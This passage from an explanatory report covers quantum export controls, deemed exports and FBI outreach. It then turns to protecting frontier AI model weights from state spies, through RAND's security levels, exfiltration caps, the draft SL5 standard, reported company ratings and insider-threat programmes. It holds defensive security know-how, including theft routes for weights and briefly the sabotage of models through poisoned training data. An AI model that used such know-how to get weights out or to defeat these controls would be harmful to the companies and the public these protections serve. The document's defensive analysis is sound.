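Quantum hardware also costs a lot to develop before it earns anything, which makes foreign money attractive. The US NCSC lists quantum technology as a priority sector for outreach and includes joint ventures and technology investments among the routes rivals use, according to ExecutiveGov's *NCSC to Prioritize Outreach Efforts in AI, Quantum Information Science Sectors*.

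Quantum computing depends on a few specialised suppliers. A handful of companies, the best known being Finland's Bluefors, make the refrigerators that reach millikelvin temperatures. These machines need helium-3, a rare gas that comes mostly from the decay of tritium, which governments have produced for nuclear weapons. Companies that use atoms or ions as qubits need extremely stable lasers from specialist makers. Silicon qubits work best in silicon purified of the isotope whose nuclei act as tiny magnets, and few plants can do this.

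These bottlenecks help governments keep equipment from thieves, but they are also a weakness. A refrigerator maker learns what many competing laboratories have ordered and sends engineers to install and repair the machines, so a spy inside one supplier could learn about the plans of much of the industry. Donald Trump's June 2026 executive order on quantum innovation made a resilient supply chain one of its priorities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ushers in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026).

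### The export controls of September 2024

On 6 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added quantum computers, and much of what goes into them, to its list of controlled exports. Whether a computer is on the list depends on how many working, connected qubits it has and how often its two-qubit operations fail. The bureau measures failures on the controlled-NOT gate, which flips one qubit if another is 1.

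| Working physical qubits | Controlled if the average error rate is |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% or lower |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% or lower |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% or lower |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% or lower |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% or lower |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% or lower |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% or lower |
| 2,000 or more | any |

A 150-qubit machine with an error rate of 0.3% is therefore not on the list, but a 400-qubit machine with the same error rate is. The error limit rises with the number of qubits because larger machines can tolerate more errors and still correct them. The controls start at 34 qubits, even though a large conventional server can simulate 34 perfect qubits exactly. The bureau argues that building that many qubits with so few errors shows a high level of engineering, which the company could then scale up. The controls leave out quantum annealers, which are more specialised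 machines that search for low-energy solutions.

The rule also covers:

- refrigerators that provide at least 600 microwatts of cooling at or below 0.1 kelvin for more than 48 hours
- conventional control chips designed to work at 4.5 kelvin or below, which would reduce the cabling
- certain amplifiers for reading very weak signals from qubits
- certain probes for testing whole wafers of chips while cold, which greatly speed up development
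- silicon and germanium enriched in particular isotopes
- qubit chips and control devices specially designed for a controlled computer.

The list also includes related software and technical know-how. Exporters need a licence for every destination unless an exception applies. The bureau presumes it will approve sales to a group made up mostly of US allies, presumes it will refuse sales to a group that includes China and Russia, and decides the rest case by case. Exporters need no individual licence for countries that have adopted equivalent controls. Britain and Canada, for example, had adopted controls with the same 34-qubit starting point earlier in 2024. This cooperation matters a lot for refrigerators, because a buyer turned down by an American maker could otherwise order from a European one.

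In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) corrected errors in the rule. Its next major relevant technology rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is about AI chips and overseas data centres. But the law firm Pillsbury advised companies to expect export controls, research-security requirements and investment screening to converge after the June 2026 orders. Johnson reported that Paul Dabbar, the deputy commerce secretary, was cautious about new quantum controls in November, though he said he wanted to make sure that American inventions "are not copied or stolen".

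Export controls do little to stop a thief from copying a file. They can make the file harder to use by denying the thief a refrigerator or silicon suitable for quantum computing. They also give prosecutors another possible charge, which doesn't require proof that the information was a trade secret or that anyone meant to help a foreign government.

### Deemed exports

American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The country is the one where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Showing a controlled chip-making process to a Chinese colleague in Colorado would count as exporting it to China, unless the colleague was a US permanent resident, whom the rules do not treat as foreign.

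The September 2024 rule would have required American employers to get a licence before sharing controlled quantum technology with staff from countries such as China and Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that this requirement would be "devastating" to progress because the field depends on those employees, so it issued a general licence, a standing permission that covers both existing staff and new hires. For the most advanced conventional chips, the equivalent permission covers only people a company already employed on 6 September 2024.

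In return, employers have to report each year which of these employees received controlled technology, in the sort of detail a licence application would contain. They also have to tell the bureau within 30 days of such a person leaving. The permission excludes anyone on the government's restricted lists, and the bureau can require a licence for a particular person if it has concerns about their access. So for now the rule gives the government information about who knows what but denies few people access. The bureau also asked companies what would happen if it withdrew the permission, which suggests it was keeping that option open.

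### The FBI's quantum team

The Washington Times (2023) reported that Charles Tahan, who led the White House's quantum coordination office, told lawmakers in June 2023 that the administration wanted companies to bring in the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security before problems began. The FBI has since announced a quantum counterintelligence team within a task force of more than 45 agencies. The team contacts companies, universities and government laboratories to help them improve their cyber defences and to coordinate investigations, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *FBI Battles Foreign Adversaries Targeting U.S. Quantum Tech, Bolstering National Security*.

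In 2024 the FBI's Chicago office and a regional group of quantum companies and universities held a symposium at Fermilab, a national physics laboratory in Illinois. Chicago Quantum Exchange's *FBI Chicago, Bloch Quantum Tech Hub partner to secure region's quantum assets* describes plans to hold the event annually and appoint a security lead for the group, if the group won federal funding. In January 2026 the FBI team was on the agenda to brief a conference on threats to the sector (Holland & Knight, *Quantum Technology*, 2026). One of the executive orders of 22 June then directed the FBI and its partner agencies to expand the team (Quantum Computing Report, 2026).

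This is a sensible way to reach small firms, which cannot easily monitor foreign intelligence services themselves. Its effect is hard to judge, because a briefing that prevents a theft leaves no public trace.

### The thin record of theft

Public cases of theft from quantum companies are hard to find. The founder of the consultancy Applied Quantum, who wrote *Quantum Tech and Espionage*, believes that an espionage campaign is under way but acknowledges that no quantum company has been publicly named as compromised. The Chicago Quantum Exchange account of the FBI symposium opens with three prosecutions, all concerning other technologies: Google's AI files, General Electric's turbines and smartphone signal filters.

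The closest examples to theft of quantum know-how involve equipment and people. *Quantum Tech and Espionage* describes a 2022 US indictment of a Russian network accused of smuggling electronics and testing equipment, some of it usable in quantum computing. In a related 2023 case, prosecutors accused a Greek businessman of helping the network get quantum cryptography hardware. The article also cites a 2019 report by the intelligence firm Strider on Chinese scientists who trained in leading Western quantum laboratories and returned to work on military-linked projects. If those scientists took home only their skills and findings that were already published, they probably broke no law.

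Its other examples need more caution. The article says the FBI used fake quantum papers to catch Evgeny Buryakov, a Russian agent arrested in New York in 2015, but the public charges concerned sanctions and financial markets. The author also describes a man in Vienna who followed him from a train to a restaurant and a hotel bar, and kept steering the conversation towards quantum technology. This could well have been an intelligence approach, but it is one person's account and nobody has identified the man.

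This thin record may mean that little theft has occurred. Much of the science is in published papers, commercial machines are immature, and a state can learn a lot by hiring people or sending students abroad. Stolen files are also worth less in quantum computing than in AI, as the superconducting chip illustrates.

The other possible explanation is that companies rarely notice theft. Google took 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads, even though it has far better logs than a typical quantum start-up. A small firm may never look, and one that does find a theft has good reason to keep quiet while trying to raise money. Prosecutors also bring few trade-secret cases each year across the whole economy. Quantum companies employ a tiny share of the workforce, so even an average rate of theft could easily produce no public case.

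The absence of cases is therefore weak evidence that theft is rare. States most likely collect know-how steadily through papers, recruitment, partnerships and conversation, and steal files less often. This is partly a guess, and the pattern may not last, because decoders, layouts and process data will be worth more as quantum computers approach commercial use or the ability to break codes.

### Would secrecy slow the science?

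Nobody yet knows which type of qubit will work best at scale, so researchers learn a lot from each other's failures as well as successes. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that research groups often borrow and improve ideas from the other side of the world, and that those that absorb new developments quickly will have a major advantage. On this view, a country that closes its laboratories mostly cuts itself off from advances made elsewhere.

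The field's reliance on foreign talent strengthens the argument. The bureau noted that more than half of American degrees in the field go to temporary residents and that experts are scarce worldwide. The Chicago Quantum Exchange reported that, by the FBI's count, over half of the people working in the American quantum sector were born abroad. If security rules drive some of these people away, the loss could be bigger than that of a stolen recipe, because those who leave will take their tacit knowledge to a competitor.

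Supporters of tighter security can reply that companies can publish some of their work and protect the rest. Many already publish what their machines achieve while keeping recipes and yields secret, and American export controls exempt published information and most research intended for publication. Supporters can also argue that the stakes are unusually high, because a hostile state can store encrypted messages now and read them once it has a powerful enough quantum computer. Getting one a few years sooner would expose more secrets while they still matter.

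Openness seems easier to justify for basic physics, and secrecy for process data, unreleased layouts and the code that runs the machines. More of the valuable knowledge will fall into the second group as the industry moves from experiments to factories. But the same work often produces both kinds of knowledge. A team that discovers why its oxide layers fail has learned some physics and improved its fabrication process, and someone has to decide how much to publish.

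## Security levels and whether a company can withstand a state

A company that can keep out a hobbyist may have little chance against an intelligence service, so anyone making a claim about its security has to specify the attacker. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute with long ties to national security work, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced a scale that pairs five classes of attacker with five levels of protection for model weights. AI companies and their critics now use the scale as a common yardstick.

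### The five levels

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Up-to-date software and sound login checks |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | The industry's usual good practice, across the whole company |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, an insider-threat programme, expert test attacks |
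| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Much tighter isolation, encrypted computation, protection against physical spying |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable services | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Fully isolated networks, physical caps on outgoing data, specialised hardware |

A company meets a level if it would probably defeat most operations of that size. The last column simplifies RAND's lists, because each level includes the ones below it and many controls get stricter from one level to the next.

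An SL4 attacker has ten times the budget of an SL3 attacker, and an SL5 attacker has a hundred times the budget of an SL4 attacker. Each class describes a kind of operation, and one country can run several kinds. China's Ministry of State Security could run ordinary operations against many companies and reserve its best people and the software flaws only it knows about for a few. Whether a company needs SL4 or SL5 therefore depends on how badly a state wants its models.

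An attacker needs only one way in. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct ways to get at the weights. Some have nothing to do with computers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, armed break-ins and military takeover. A company with excellent network security but careless hiring could still remain at SL2.

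### The technical controls

Keeping fewer copies of the weights is the cheapest control. Every server, backup or laptop that holds them is another place to steal them from, and some developers still keep weights on researchers' own machines, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. If all the copies are in a few monitored data centres, a thief who takes over a researcher's laptop has to go deeper into the network, where security staff have a better chance of noticing. But the company can only cut the number so far, because a popular model has to run on many machines at once.

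Limits on outgoing data work because a model's weights are huge and its answers are small. Suppose a cluster of machines holds one copy of a four-terabyte model and produces 100,000 word-pieces a second, at four bytes each, or 400 kilobytes a second. If the company caps the outgoing connection at that rate, sending out the whole model would take 116 days, compared with nine hours over a one-gigabit connection. A thief could shrink the file to a quarter of its size by storing each number less precisely, which would cut the time to 29 days.

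A large company runs many such clusters, however. A thief inside a hundred of them could take a different piece of the shrunken file from each and finish in about seven hours, but the stolen data would have to displace every answer to customers, and someone would notice. Using only 1% of the capacity would take about a month and might pass for normal traffic. So the company also has to count the total across all its clusters and check that the outgoing data is the model's answers. A cap does not stop someone from carrying the file out on a disk.

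Requiring two people to approve any copying protects against one corrupt or blackmailed employee, and against a hacker who has one employee's login. The company can enforce this by splitting the decryption key so that neither person can use it alone. If one in a hundred authorised employees would help a spy, and the two approvers are independent, the chance that both would help is one in ten thousand. Real approvers are less independent, because a junior engineer may approve whatever a manager sends, and the same malware can infect both their laptops. Rotating the pairs and monitoring staff help somewhat.

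Companies routinely encrypt weights on disk and on the network. But a processor has to decrypt them to use them, and an attacker who controls the machine can then read them. Confidential computing largely prevents this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the chip, which encrypts whatever it sends back out, so an administrator or hacker who controls the rest of the machine sees only encrypted data.

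Today's AI chips do this only in part. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's main processor to isolate memory and check code, and that commercial designs aren't meant to resist someone with physical access. Current chips also can't stop an attacker from combining operations that are harmless on their own. For example, one approved program might copy weights into a work area, and another might write that area to a log. New chip features take years to develop, so a company that wants them in 2029 has to press its suppliers now.

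An "air-gapped" network has no connection to outside networks, so a hacker abroad cannot reach it directly. Attackers usually get around this by having someone carry malware in. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, reached an air-gapped Iranian uranium plant, probably on a USB drive, and damaged its centrifuges. Stealing model weights this way would be harder, because the attacker would also have to get terabytes of data out.

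Hardware checks help companies detect altered or impostor machines. In remote attestation, a chip uses a key that only it holds to sign a record of the software loaded at startup. The company compares this record with the approved version before sending any model weights. This catches tampered firmware but is much less useful if an attacker changed the chip itself before delivery, so companies also need to inspect components and know their suppliers.

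### The draft standard for SL5

The RAND report left many details for others to work out, especially for the top level, SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, published version 0.1 of its standard a year later. About 100 engineers and security specialists contributed, some from frontier AI companies. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to make the switch within six months of deciding to. The first version concentrates on the measures that take longest, such as shielded buildings and new chips.

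The design has two layers. The outer one is an isolated network for training, research and internal use of models, which can span several sites. It contains small "weight enclaves", each in a single building, with the only machines that handle the weights of the most sensitive models. Nobody can write code interactively in an enclave, and every program has to pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs there. Researchers and the AI models that run experiments mostly work in the outer network, under looser rules.

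The buildings would follow an adapted version of the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. They would have no windows unless safety codes required them, no wireless devices, and shielding to keep spies outside from reading radio signals leaked by equipment. Two fully vetted people would have to be present at all times. Guards would have five minutes to respond to an alarm if sensitive material is out in the open and 15 if it is locked away.

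This would be a big change for companies whose researchers are used to working from a laptop in a café. Training may suffer even more. A company that trains one model across several data centres has to exchange updates between them that can be as large as the model, and the cap on an enclave's outgoing data would block those exchanges. Staff would have to carry encrypted drives between buildings instead. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that some kinds of training could work with one exchange a day, but they accept that distributed training may be infeasible under the rule.

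The draft also leaves two large questions open. One is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The other is whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data, which an attacker could use to sabotage a model inside the isolated network. The draft is best read as a list of things to start building, because no company has announced a finished facility of this kind that outsiders have tried to break into.

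RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) adapted the security scale for weights to algorithmic insights, with five matching levels and 44 ways an attacker could get the insights. A company can lock weights in an enclave that few people enter, but much of its research staff needs the insights every day, and a visitor can pick one up from a screen. The framework describes what each level of protection would take, but doesn't tell companies which level to choose. Reaching a given level is probably harder for insights than for weights, because bandwidth caps can't stop the theft of an insight short enough to fit in a sentence.

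### What the companies say about their own security

Anthropic has been the most explicit of the three leading American developers about which attackers it expects to stop. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tightened its security and described more than 100 controls, including limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to weights. In a risk report in August 2026, it said that its security for models at least as capable as Opus 4 was still not good enough. It classed sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer could stop such attackers.

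OpenAI said in a June 2024 blog post that its research systems allowed outgoing connections only to approved destinations, and that access to sensitive resources such as model weights needed more than one person's approval. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) reported in November that the company had since recruited from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to help it deal with foreign spies. Former intelligence officers know how a foreign service picks and approaches its targets, which engineers usually don't, but hiring them doesn't fix weaknesses in chips or networks.

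Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, bases its security goals on RAND's scale. In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, it recommended protection at roughly SL2 for models with certain dangerous abilities, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. These targets apply once a model reaches a threshold and don't show what level Google has reached. Google also argued that one company's security does much less good if other companies don't match it.

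### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies spend too little on security given the risks they describe, and that the government should require them to do more.

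Anthropic disputed the report's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the Financial Times story, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

A reviewer who can't see inside a company may miss weaknesses as easily as working controls, so Anthropic's objection, though fair, doesn't show that the rating was too low. Anthropic's August report also fits the rating quite well. SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, and a company whose safeguards don't cover sophisticated insiders is arguably just short of SL3. A separate analysis, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, had also put frontier AI companies at roughly that level.

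The same analysis describes a breach at Anthropic in April 2026. An unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach a new model, Mythos Preview, on the day Anthropic released it to a limited set of partners. Querying a model is very different from holding its weights, but the group got past controls on a model that Anthropic was restricting, and seems to have done so without a state's resources.

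Two anonymous sources and an outside review are weak evidence for an exact level, but moderately good evidence that neither company has reached SL4. Nobody disputes that neither is near SL5. The reported ratings don't cover Google, whose older and much larger security operation may do better.

### Can any company do it alone?

Many security specialists conclude that no company can stop a leading intelligence service without government help. The argument runs as follows:

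1. At least one leading service will treat frontier model weights as a top priority and pay for the operation.
2. A company needs SL5 to have a good chance of defeating such an operation.
3. SL5 requires isolation that conflicts with selling the model to the public.
4. No company has SL5, and a company that paid for it alone would fall behind its competitors.
5. So a company without help will lose its weights if such a service decides to take them.

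Some evidence supports the first premise. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 8 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence and helps defend government networks, said foreign intelligence services are "actively targeting" AI companies. Constantin reports that the head of the intelligence firm Strider says spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries, though Strider sells protection against such spies and so has a reason to say this. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that Chinese cyber activity rose 150% in 2024, and notes that Chinese hackers have breached Microsoft, the State Department and American telecoms companies.

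None of this shows that stealing from AI companies is a top priority in RAND's sense. An intelligence service can run only a few operations with a thousand people and a billion dollars, and it may prefer to target military plans or diplomatic secrets. China also has alternatives to theft, such as distilling American models, hiring researchers and building its own models. The case for treating AI companies as top-priority targets will probably become more plausible as models get better at AI research. Thiergart and colleagues' main example of a company that needs SL5 is one close to fully automating its research, because a thief who stole its model would also get something like a research staff.

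The second premise follows almost directly from how RAND defined the levels. A weaker defence could still sometimes succeed, because a large operation can fail through bad luck or a mistake, but no board should count on that.

The third premise is too strong. The draft standard isolates the network on which a company trains and uses models internally. The company could still sell other models from ordinary data centres and accept more risk there. Isolation would protect each model during the months before release, when it is worth most to a thief. But the protection mostly ends on release day, when the weights have to move to machines that customers can reach. A company could avoid this by keeping its best model for internal use, but it would give up a lot of revenue.

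Competition makes the fourth premise fairly convincing. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account of the Financial Times story, noted that stronger security could be very expensive for the companies. Carrying drives between buildings and waiting for signed code would also slow research. Nevo argues that market forces alone won't solve the problem, even though companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. One reason they won't is that a company whose model is stolen loses only its lead, while other people bear much of the harm if a hostile state uses the model for cyberattacks.

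As of 2026, no company has reached SL5 or can withstand a state, and Anthropic more or less concedes this. That could change, since companies had no strong reason to start on shielded buildings and specialised chips until recently. A rich company that started now might get most of the way by the end of the decade, though vetting staff against a hostile intelligence service is hard without access to its own government's files.

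### Delay, ageing weights and other objections

Some people reply that a company only needs to delay the thief, because weights go out of date. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said in June 2026 that the American lead over China was only six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of seven months. If an intelligence service needs two years for each theft, and the stolen weights are seven months ahead of its own country's models, it has a better model than they do for less than a third of the time.

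That calculation assumes the thief has to start again after each theft. An intruder who stays inside the network can take each new model as it appears, and an intelligence service that spends a year getting in will copy the model in use when it succeeds, not the one in use when it began. A stolen model's ageing therefore limits the damage from a single theft but does not protect against an intruder who stays. Delay works only if the company keeps finding and removing intruders. Any boost a stolen model gave to the thief's own research would also remain after the model was outdated.

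The size of the lead is uncertain too. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have very good models that they keep private. If so, they have less to gain from stealing an American one.

A better objection is that the argument does little to help companies decide what to do next. Companies at SL3 still have good reason to move to SL4, even though perfect protection is impossible. Very few operations require SL5 to stop them. For the price of one, an intelligence service could run a hundred that SL4 would stop, and it probably does run many more of these. Moving from SL3 to SL4 would stop most of them and force the service to use scarce people and secret software flaws to steal anything. The service might then decide that the model was not worth it.

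The remaining objection is that a government could help, which the argument allows for because its conclusion covers only companies acting alone. Governments have intelligence about particular attackers, the legal power to investigate people in depth, and long experience of running isolated networks, all of which companies lack. But secrets are stolen from governments too. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA employee whom the agency had vetted and given a security clearance, copied a large collection of its hacking tools from an isolated network, and WikiLeaks published them the next year. Government methods would raise a company's security level considerably, but they don't guarantee SL5.

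### Help from the US government

The US government began to offer more help in 2026, though it has published few details. In June, Trump signed a national security memo that directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The memo's main purpose was to speed up the government's own use of AI.

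The NSA's dealings with the companies have the same two purposes. Tim Kosiba, an NSA official, said in August that the agency was having many conversations with frontier model companies, according to Defense One (2026). Kosiba didn't name the companies or say whether the NSA had access to unreleased models. Access could mean using a model through the company's service, using a model to test the security of classified networks, or running a copy inside a government system, which would put the weights in one more place.

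The NSA also has an AI security unit, which promotes secure development and use of AI in national security systems and the defence industry, according to NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) A frontier company with defence contracts could presumably benefit, but the unit's stated mission doesn't include protecting every company's weights.

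The NSA went further in its statement of 8 December, saying it was working with AI companies to defend their technology and people against foreign spies so that they could develop "at full speed with confidence". The statement is harder to interpret because it came just after media reports that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research and that AI companies had paused such work under pressure from the agency (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against*, 2026). The NSA denied that it was slowing down technology. It did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow the research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

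A government agency that helps a company protect a discovery learns about it, and may then want a say in who else learns about it. The NSA also collects foreign intelligence, so it has its own uses for strong AI models and for weaknesses in encryption. A company that needs help against a state may still find the help worth accepting, but it should agree in writing with the agency on what the agency can see and how it can use that information.

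The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is the main agency for catching spies inside the United States. It can warn a company about a suspect employee or an intrusion that the company has missed, and it has search and arrest powers that no security team has. It joined the NSA in the September advisory on distillation. An executive order expanded the FBI's quantum team, but there is still no equivalent order for AI companies.

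Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*). Trump said it would keep America in the lead (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies, so companies could eventually ask the Force for counterintelligence help. But its mandate is much broader than that, and a company under attack today would do better to call the FBI.

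### Legal requirements

The law requires much less of AI companies than SL5 does. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised copying or modification by insiders or outsiders. A company that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company chooses the level of protection, so one that openly aims for SL2 could comply.

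The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice that details this requirement has signatories state which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. That is roughly SL3, so a company could satisfy the code and still be unable to stop the Ministry of State Security.

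In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to most countries. In May the department said it would withdraw the rule, before most of it had taken effect. The rule would have done little to protect weights stored in the United States from theft, because it dealt with where companies could send them.

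There is a good economic argument for Neuberger's call for a requirement. If every frontier developer had to reach SL4 by a certain date, a careful company would not fall behind a careless American competitor, although foreign competitors would still gain. Requiring SL5 now would be premature, because nobody has shown how to meet it while training across several sites. Any such law would also have to give inspectors access to the companies' internal systems, or regulators would face the same dispute as RAND and Anthropic.

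## Insider-threat controls

Most controls at the higher security levels keep outsiders away from a company's files. They do much less to stop someone like Linwei Ding, who had permission to open the files he copied from Google. Companies address this risk with insider-threat programmes, which combine hiring checks, access limits, monitoring, reporting and investigation.

Insiders include contractors and executives as well as ordinary staff. CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, also counts people who used to have access, since a former employee may still have a working password or a copy of the files. Its definition of insider threat includes unintentional harm.

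### Five kinds of insider

Insiders become a threat at different times and for different reasons, so a control that stops one kind may do nothing about another.

- A planted insider takes the job in order to steal. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American security-training company, found that a software engineer it had just hired was a North Korean using a stolen identity. Malware had started loading on his new laptop as soon as it arrived.
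- A recruited insider takes the job honestly and later agrees to help an outsider. Prosecutors accused two Twitter employees of passing users' private information to Saudi officials, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*. A jury convicted one of them, Ahmad Abouammo, in 2022, and he appealed.
- A volunteer makes the first approach. In 2020 Jonathan Toebbe, a US Navy nuclear engineer, posted a sample of submarine documents to a foreign government and offered to sell more. That government gave the package to the FBI.
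- A coerced insider helps because someone has threatened them or their relatives, or knows about a debt or an affair. Anthropic's stock-market filing warns that state-backed actors could put pressure on its staff, Constantin reports.
- A careless insider means no harm. In 2023 Samsung engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT to get help with it.

Checks before hiring mostly help against planted insiders. The US Defense Department's personnel security researchers studied Americans caught spying from 1947 onward and found that more had volunteered than had been recruited. Most of the people studied were government employees and soldiers, so the mix at AI companies may differ. Still, a company that stops checking employees after their first day will probably miss most insider threats.

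### Deciding what to protect

CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* (2022) contains 22 practices, and the first is to know and protect the organisation's critical assets. The US NCSC publishes a guide for companies that run critical infrastructure and a framework for judging how mature an insider-threat programme is. Since 2012, federal agencies have had to meet minimum standards, which include putting a senior official in charge of the programme, having trained analysts and monitoring classified networks. These standards don't bind private companies, but are a reasonable starting point for them.

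The ranking of critical assets should be short enough to use. For each asset, the company asks how much a rival state would gain from it, who can reach it and how it could be stolen. A frontier AI company would probably put unreleased weights and recent research findings at the top, while a quantum company might choose its fabrication recipes. The list should also include the meeting rooms where people discuss secrets, which few companies would think to add.

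### Checks before hiring

The basic check is whether the applicant is who they claim to be. An employer can interview them on camera, compare their face with an identity document and telephone former employers on numbers it finds itself. It should also ask about outside jobs, company directorships and money from foreign talent plans. Sending the laptop only to a verified address hinders North Korean schemes to get workers hired under false identities, which often rely on an accomplice in the United States to receive the laptop.

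Anthropic wrote in its filing that people using false identities have tried to get jobs there and that it expects more to try. Identity checks work fairly well against these applicants but do little against an engineer with a real identity and degree who has secretly agreed to work for an intelligence service. Companies can't vet people as deeply as governments can, and some employers would like to use nationality as a substitute for deeper vetting, which raises separate legal and practical problems.

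### Access and monitoring

Limiting access to people who need it reduces the risk of theft even if the company never catches anyone. Suppose one employee in a thousand would steal. A design document open to 2,000 people is open to two thieves on average. If only 50 people can read it, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of them is a thief.

AI companies now apply this rule to buildings as well as files. Constantin reports that OpenAI has walled off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and keeps public and private meeting rooms in separate areas. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Under these limits, researchers learn less from colleagues on other projects and fewer people can spot a mistake, so it makes sense to restrict the most valuable findings tightly and leave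 ordinary work fairly open.

Monitoring covers the people who still have access. A typical system collects records of files opened, uploads, printing, USB drives, logins and badge scans, then compares each person's behaviour with their own past and with that of people in similar jobs. Combining records is often more revealing than any single one. Ding's badge scans, for instance, would have looked suspicious only to someone who knew he was in China.

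An analyst should look for an ordinary explanation before treating an alert as a sign of theft. An engineer who suddenly opens 300 files may have changed teams. Monitoring can also miss theft, because photographing a screen with a phone or memorizing what is on it creates no upload.

### Colleagues, case review and departures

Colleagues notice things that software can't, such as a person who is always in the wrong part of the building or who asks for details they don't need. In a 2024 survey of workplace fraud by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 43% of cases were discovered through a tip, about three times as many as through any other method. About half of the tips came from employees. Spies may be more careful than fraudsters, but the survey suggests that a reporting line is worth the cost. A company should tell staff to report suspicious behavior rather than national origin,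 because otherwise most reports will reflect prejudice.

Security, legal and human resources staff should then review the case together. Security staff can interpret the logs. Lawyers know what the company may search and how to keep evidence usable in court. Human resources staff may know that the person is ill, in a dispute with a manager or about to transfer. The group can close the case, ask the employee for an explanation, reduce their access, investigate further or call the FBI. Cutting access to the most sensitive files is often the best early step because the company can restore it the same day if the suspicion was wrong.

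The group also has to decide whether to let the suspect know about the investigation. Google alerted Ding by questioning him before it had found his earlier uploads.

In the intellectual property thefts that CERT has studied, many insiders took something in the month before they left. When someone resigns, the company should review their recent activity, collect its devices and close all their accounts at an agreed time. It should also remind them in writing what they may not take. Companies should do the same for contractors, whose accounts are easier to forget. The review should start with the last month but also look further back, because the person may have been copying files for a year.

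### The recording device at OpenAI

On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into a USB port on the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room where executives discussed research, product plans and dealings with governments. Someone had concealed the device in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September. This account comes from a criminal complaint described in the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

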